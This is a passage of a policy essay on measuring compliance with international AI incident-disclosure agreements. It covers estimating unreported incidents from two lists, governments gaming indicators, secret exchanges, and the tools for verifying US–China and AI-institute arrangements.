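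An assessor shouldn't average the five results. A government with a clear text, a staffed office and perfect test replies could score 100% on the first three levels, 10% on performance and 0% on effect. Its average would be 62%, even though it had withheld nine in ten incidents.

### Forty notices against six

If the parties to Agreement A sent each other 40 notices in a year and the parties to Agreement B sent six, an official who counted notices would rate A much higher.

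| | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 40 | 6 |
| Notices owed | About 200 | 8 |
| Completeness | 20% | 75% |
| Delay | Median of 45 days | Two days at most |
| Incidents nobody reported | About 160 | 2 |
| Share of all owed notices that arrived within 72 hours | At most 10% | 75% |

The last row gives the most useful single figure because it counts a missing notice as late, so a government can't improve it by reporting only its easy cases quickly. Half of A's notices took 45 days or longer, so at most 20 of the 200 arrived within 72 hours.

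With only eight incidents, B's parties may have had a good year by luck. If the assessor treats the eight as a sample of how the parties usually behave, the parties' underlying rate could be as low as 35%, at 95% confidence. The equivalent upper limit for A is about 26%, so B still does better.

The ranking could mislead in two ways. If B's two missing notices concerned the only incidents that endangered lives, its 75% would hide a serious failure, so the assessor should list the missing incidents by severity. A may also have had the larger effect. If its parties shared nothing before they signed, the 40 warnings they now receive are a bigger change than B's six notices, however late the warnings arrive.

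### Estimating the total from two lists

The assessor of Agreement B knew that the parties owed eight notices. More often, an assessor will have two incomplete lists, one of official notices and one of incidents from other sources. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count the fish in a lake, so they mark some, release them and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose a government has sent 12 notices, outsiders have found 20 incidents that required one, and eight incidents appear on both lists. The estimate is:

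total incidents = official notices × outside incidents / incidents on both lists = 12 × 20 / 8 = 30

As with WHO's unofficial outbreak reports, the share of incidents found by outsiders that are also on the official list (8 of 20, or 40%) estimates how complete that list is. If the 12 incidents on the official list are 40% of the total, there were 30 in all. The two lists together contain 24 different incidents (12 + 20 − 8), so the estimate implies six more that neither the government nor the outsiders found.

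The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Prominent incidents usually break this assumption, as large outbreaks do. In the next example, the true total is 50.

| | Incidents | On the official list | On the outside list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
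| Obscure | 40 | 4 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Total | 50 | 12 | 20 | 7.6 |

The expected overlap rounds to eight, so the assessor would probably see the same numbers as before and estimate 30 incidents and 40% completeness, when the true completeness is 24%. If the same incidents tend to reach both lists, the overlap is too large, the estimated total is too low, and the government's reporting looks more complete than it is.

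She could make a separate estimate for each group. The formula then correctly gives 10 prominent incidents (8 × 8 / 6.4) and 40 obscure ones (4 × 12 / 1.2). But in practice only one or two obscure incidents would be on both lists, so one more or fewer would change the estimate a lot.

The estimate can also make reporting look less complete than it is. A government may not bother to send a notice about an incident its partner has already read about in the press. If this reduced the overlap from eight to four, the estimated total would rise to 60 and estimated completeness would fall to 20%. The agreement could prevent this by requiring a notice even when an incident is already public.

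A reluctant government may do the opposite and report incidents only after journalists have exposed them. The overlap would then be large even though the government had volunteered little. The assessor can check for this by comparing the dates of the official and press reports. If five of the eight shared incidents reached the official list only after the press had reported them, the government volunteered only three of the outsiders' 20 incidents, or 15%.

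Even if the lists are independent, eight matches out of 20 is weak evidence, because chance could produce that result if the government's true reporting rate were anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Whether or not the lists are independent, the rate can't be above 50%, because together they name 24 incidents and the government reported only 12 of them.

That limit depends on matching the incidents correctly. An official notice might mention "a cloud provider in July" while a newspaper names the company, and an assessor who missed the connection would count one incident twice, which would raise the estimated total and make the government look worse. She also has to remove from the outside list any incidents that don't meet the agreement's definition, which she can't do if the agreement doesn't have one.

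Victims, security researchers, insurers and journalists could contribute to the outside list. Evaluators working inside AI companies could become another source. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. However, an evaluator who can read a company's logs but can't disclose how many incidents they contain adds nothing to the list.

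### Three AI arrangements under the test

In the next table, "unknown" means that an answer may exist but outsiders can't see it. "Undefined" means that no answer exists, because the parties haven't decided what they owe. The entries describe the public record in early December 2026.

| Level | AI institutes' network | US–China channel | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Not met: no amount owed and no deadline | Not met: no threshold and no deadline for notices | Partly met: the questions follow 11 actions, but no company has to answer |
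| Working machinery | Partly met: staffed institutes and a coordinator, with uneven duties on companies | Staffing unknown; domestic duties incomplete in both countries | Met for collecting reports |
| Use | Met for joint tests; replies to test messages unknown | Unknown | Companies report through a questionnaire, so there is no line to test |
| Performance against what was owed | Undefined | Completeness undefined; number, speed and quality of notices unknown | Completeness undefined; accuracy of answers unknown |
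| Effect on the recipient | One corrected score and better methods; effect on launches or policies unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The governments could remove many of the unknowns by publishing information they already have, such as the number of test messages they sent. To remove an "undefined", they would have to negotiate. For example, the G7 would have to agree on a list of companies that ought to file Hiroshima reports.

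The US and Chinese governments publish the dates of comparable military talks, which makes the unknowns about their AI channel stand out. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to set up the channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Defence officials then held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Another military group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The military groups are much older than the AI dialogue, so it would be unfair to expect equal progress. But publishing the dates of the military talks revealed no military secrets, and the governments could publish the date and participants of an AI session just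 as safely.

### If the exchange is secret

A government might say that it shares a great deal but can't show it. This could well be true, because a useful warning may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Outsiders may not be able to tell an active secret exchange from an abandoned one, but governments can show that an exchange is active without publishing any notices.

Governments could each publish how many notices they sent and received, so that outsiders can compare the figures. If Washington reported sending 12 and Beijing reported receiving nine, either three did not arrive or the two sides counted differently, and both governments would have a reason to find out which. A precise total can reveal too much in a year with few notices, since "one notice" might confirm a rumour about a particular company. Publishing ranges such as "one to five", or publishing a year late, would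 reduce that risk.

Partners could also rate each other confidentially. In a network of ten institutes, nine partners could rate each institute, and the coordinator could publish the average without revealing who complained. This doesn't work between two governments, because each has only one possible rater. The tax reviews suggest that partners also have a reason to be polite. Factual questions, such as how many notices arrived after the deadline, leave less room for politeness than asking for a general opinion.

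An auditor whom both sides trust could read the two logs and publish only the results of the test, but rivals may not be able to agree on an auditor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to limit AI development, would avoid this problem by requiring its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, so that each can reach its own conclusion. Similarly, two auditors, one from each country, could work from the same logs and publish the figures on which they agree.

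An auditor would still miss an incident that neither government had logged. The audit can replace "unknown" with a number for test replies, delays and quality, but measuring completeness requires the second list.

### If governments aim at the indicators

Once officials know what an assessor will measure, they can raise their score without improving their conduct, for example by sending many trivial notices. That would raise a raw count of notices but not completeness, which counts only incidents the agreement covers. The recipient can also record what share of the notices it could use. If that share fell from 60% to 5% while the number of notices rose, the assessor would know that the sender was padding the count.

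Delay is easier to manipulate. If a government's deadline starts when it classifies an incident as serious, it can postpone the classification. But if the assessor also publishes the time from a company's first report to the notice, postponing the classification makes that time longer. Pairs of measures like these are harder to game than single ones, because a government that manipulates one usually makes the other worse.

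A government can also avoid learning about incidents. If the assessor scored a government only on the share of known incidents it passed on, a government that asked its companies nothing could score 100% by reporting the one case it happened to hear about. This is a strong reason to use the outside list and to make the domestic reporting duty a separate requirement in the test.

Besides allowing unannounced test messages, the parties could let the assessor choose, without notice, which incidents' records she examines. A government might still prepare well for anything she could plausibly check. For a contact point, that would be good, because staying ready for tests would also prepare the office for emergencies.

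### If strict terms keep governments away

There is good evidence that both Washington and Beijing dislike constraints on AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended the Geneva talks of 2024 and said that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Trump said in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

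A duty to disclose incidents is less demanding than a limit on development, but a suspicious government could see it as a trap too. The government would be telling a rival where its systems had failed, and it might expect the rival to hide its own failures.

Whether a stricter agreement is worth a smaller membership depends on how much information each version produces. Suppose a strict agreement attracts four governments that have 30 serious incidents a year between them, and they report 80%. A loose one attracts 12 governments with 100 incidents a year, and they report 15%. The strict agreement produces 24 notices a year and the loose one 15. If the loose agreement's members reported 30%, it would produce 30 notices, more than the strict one. The choice also depends on which governments stay out, because a strict agreement without the United States and China would miss the countries where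 companies build the most capable models.

Governments could start with the parts of the test that reveal least. Test messages disclose nothing about either side's AI systems. A promise to answer questions within a day reveals only what the answering government chooses to say. Once both governments have kept those promises for a year, they could add a narrow threshold, such as unauthorised entry into the other country's networks. The United States and China have already moved in small steps. Six months after the disappointing talks in Geneva, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

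Governments that take a gradual approach may stop after the easy steps. With a dated plan for the later steps, an assessor could at least tell when that had happened.

Measurement can also make an agreement easier to sign. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that effective ways to check compliance could help bring about agreements on AI development, as they have for earlier treaties. They were writing about limits on AI, where a side that complies alone may fall behind. Their argument also applies to disclosure to some extent, because a government will be more willing to admit its failures if it can tell whether its rival does the same.

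Finally, most of the test's outside parts don't require governments' consent. Researchers can read an agreement's text, examine domestic laws and build a list of incidents even if the parties want no assessment. The parties' refusal would leave several cells in the table at "unknown", but the table could still be published.

### What proposals to limit AI can contribute

Most of the tools for checking AI agreements were designed to check limits on AI development, and researchers have worked out in much less detail how to check a duty to disclose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies.

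A limit forbids an activity, such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips for months, so inspectors can look for the chips, the buildings and the electricity. A duty to disclose requires a government to report an event, which may last a few minutes and leave only a log file. To prove a breach, an assessor must show that the incident happened, that the government knew about it and that no notice arrived. The last point is easy because the recipient knows what it received. The government's knowledge, which hardly matters for a limit on training, is much harder to prove.

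*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete survey of the tools. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people and three on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

| Tool | Use in checking a limit on AI | Use in checking a duty to disclose |
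|---|---|---|
| Chip security features, network taps and power sensors | Show what large groups of chips are doing | Little, except that protected logs could help reconstruct an incident |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reveal a forbidden project | Reveal an unreported incident and who knew about it |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent accounts | The same |
| National intelligence | Find hidden data centres | Find hidden incidents and supply a second list |
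| Authentication of evaluations | Prove which model the evaluators tested | Prove that a shared result describes the model in use |

Whistleblowers are probably the most useful tool on the list, because they can reveal what officials knew. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but of uncertain effectiveness, since much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then 64% if 20 people know, but only 23% if five do. A secret training project would involve many people, whereas a small security team might be able to hide an incident. The programmes are therefore likely to work less well for checking disclosure than for checking limits on training, although neither use needs new technology.

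Authentication would let institutes check that the test results they exchange apply to the models companies released. Without it, an institute has to trust its partner's result, even though the company may have changed the model after the test. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a protected area of a chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side sees the other's secrets. The evaluators could then confirm that the model's code and weights match those in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. That is a serious problem between rivals, but less serious for the British and American institutes, which mainly need protection against mistakes and unannounced updates.

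Baker and colleagues separate checking what a government declares from looking for what it hasn't declared. An assessor of incident notices can do the same, since a government whose notices are all accurate may still have left some incidents unreported. She can use documents and interviews to check each notice's accuracy, and whistleblowers and the second list to look for missing notices.

In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach. An AI agreement could treat unanswered questions the same way. If a government had a day to answer its partner's question about a suspected incident and did not reply, the partner could record a breach without proving that the incident had happened.
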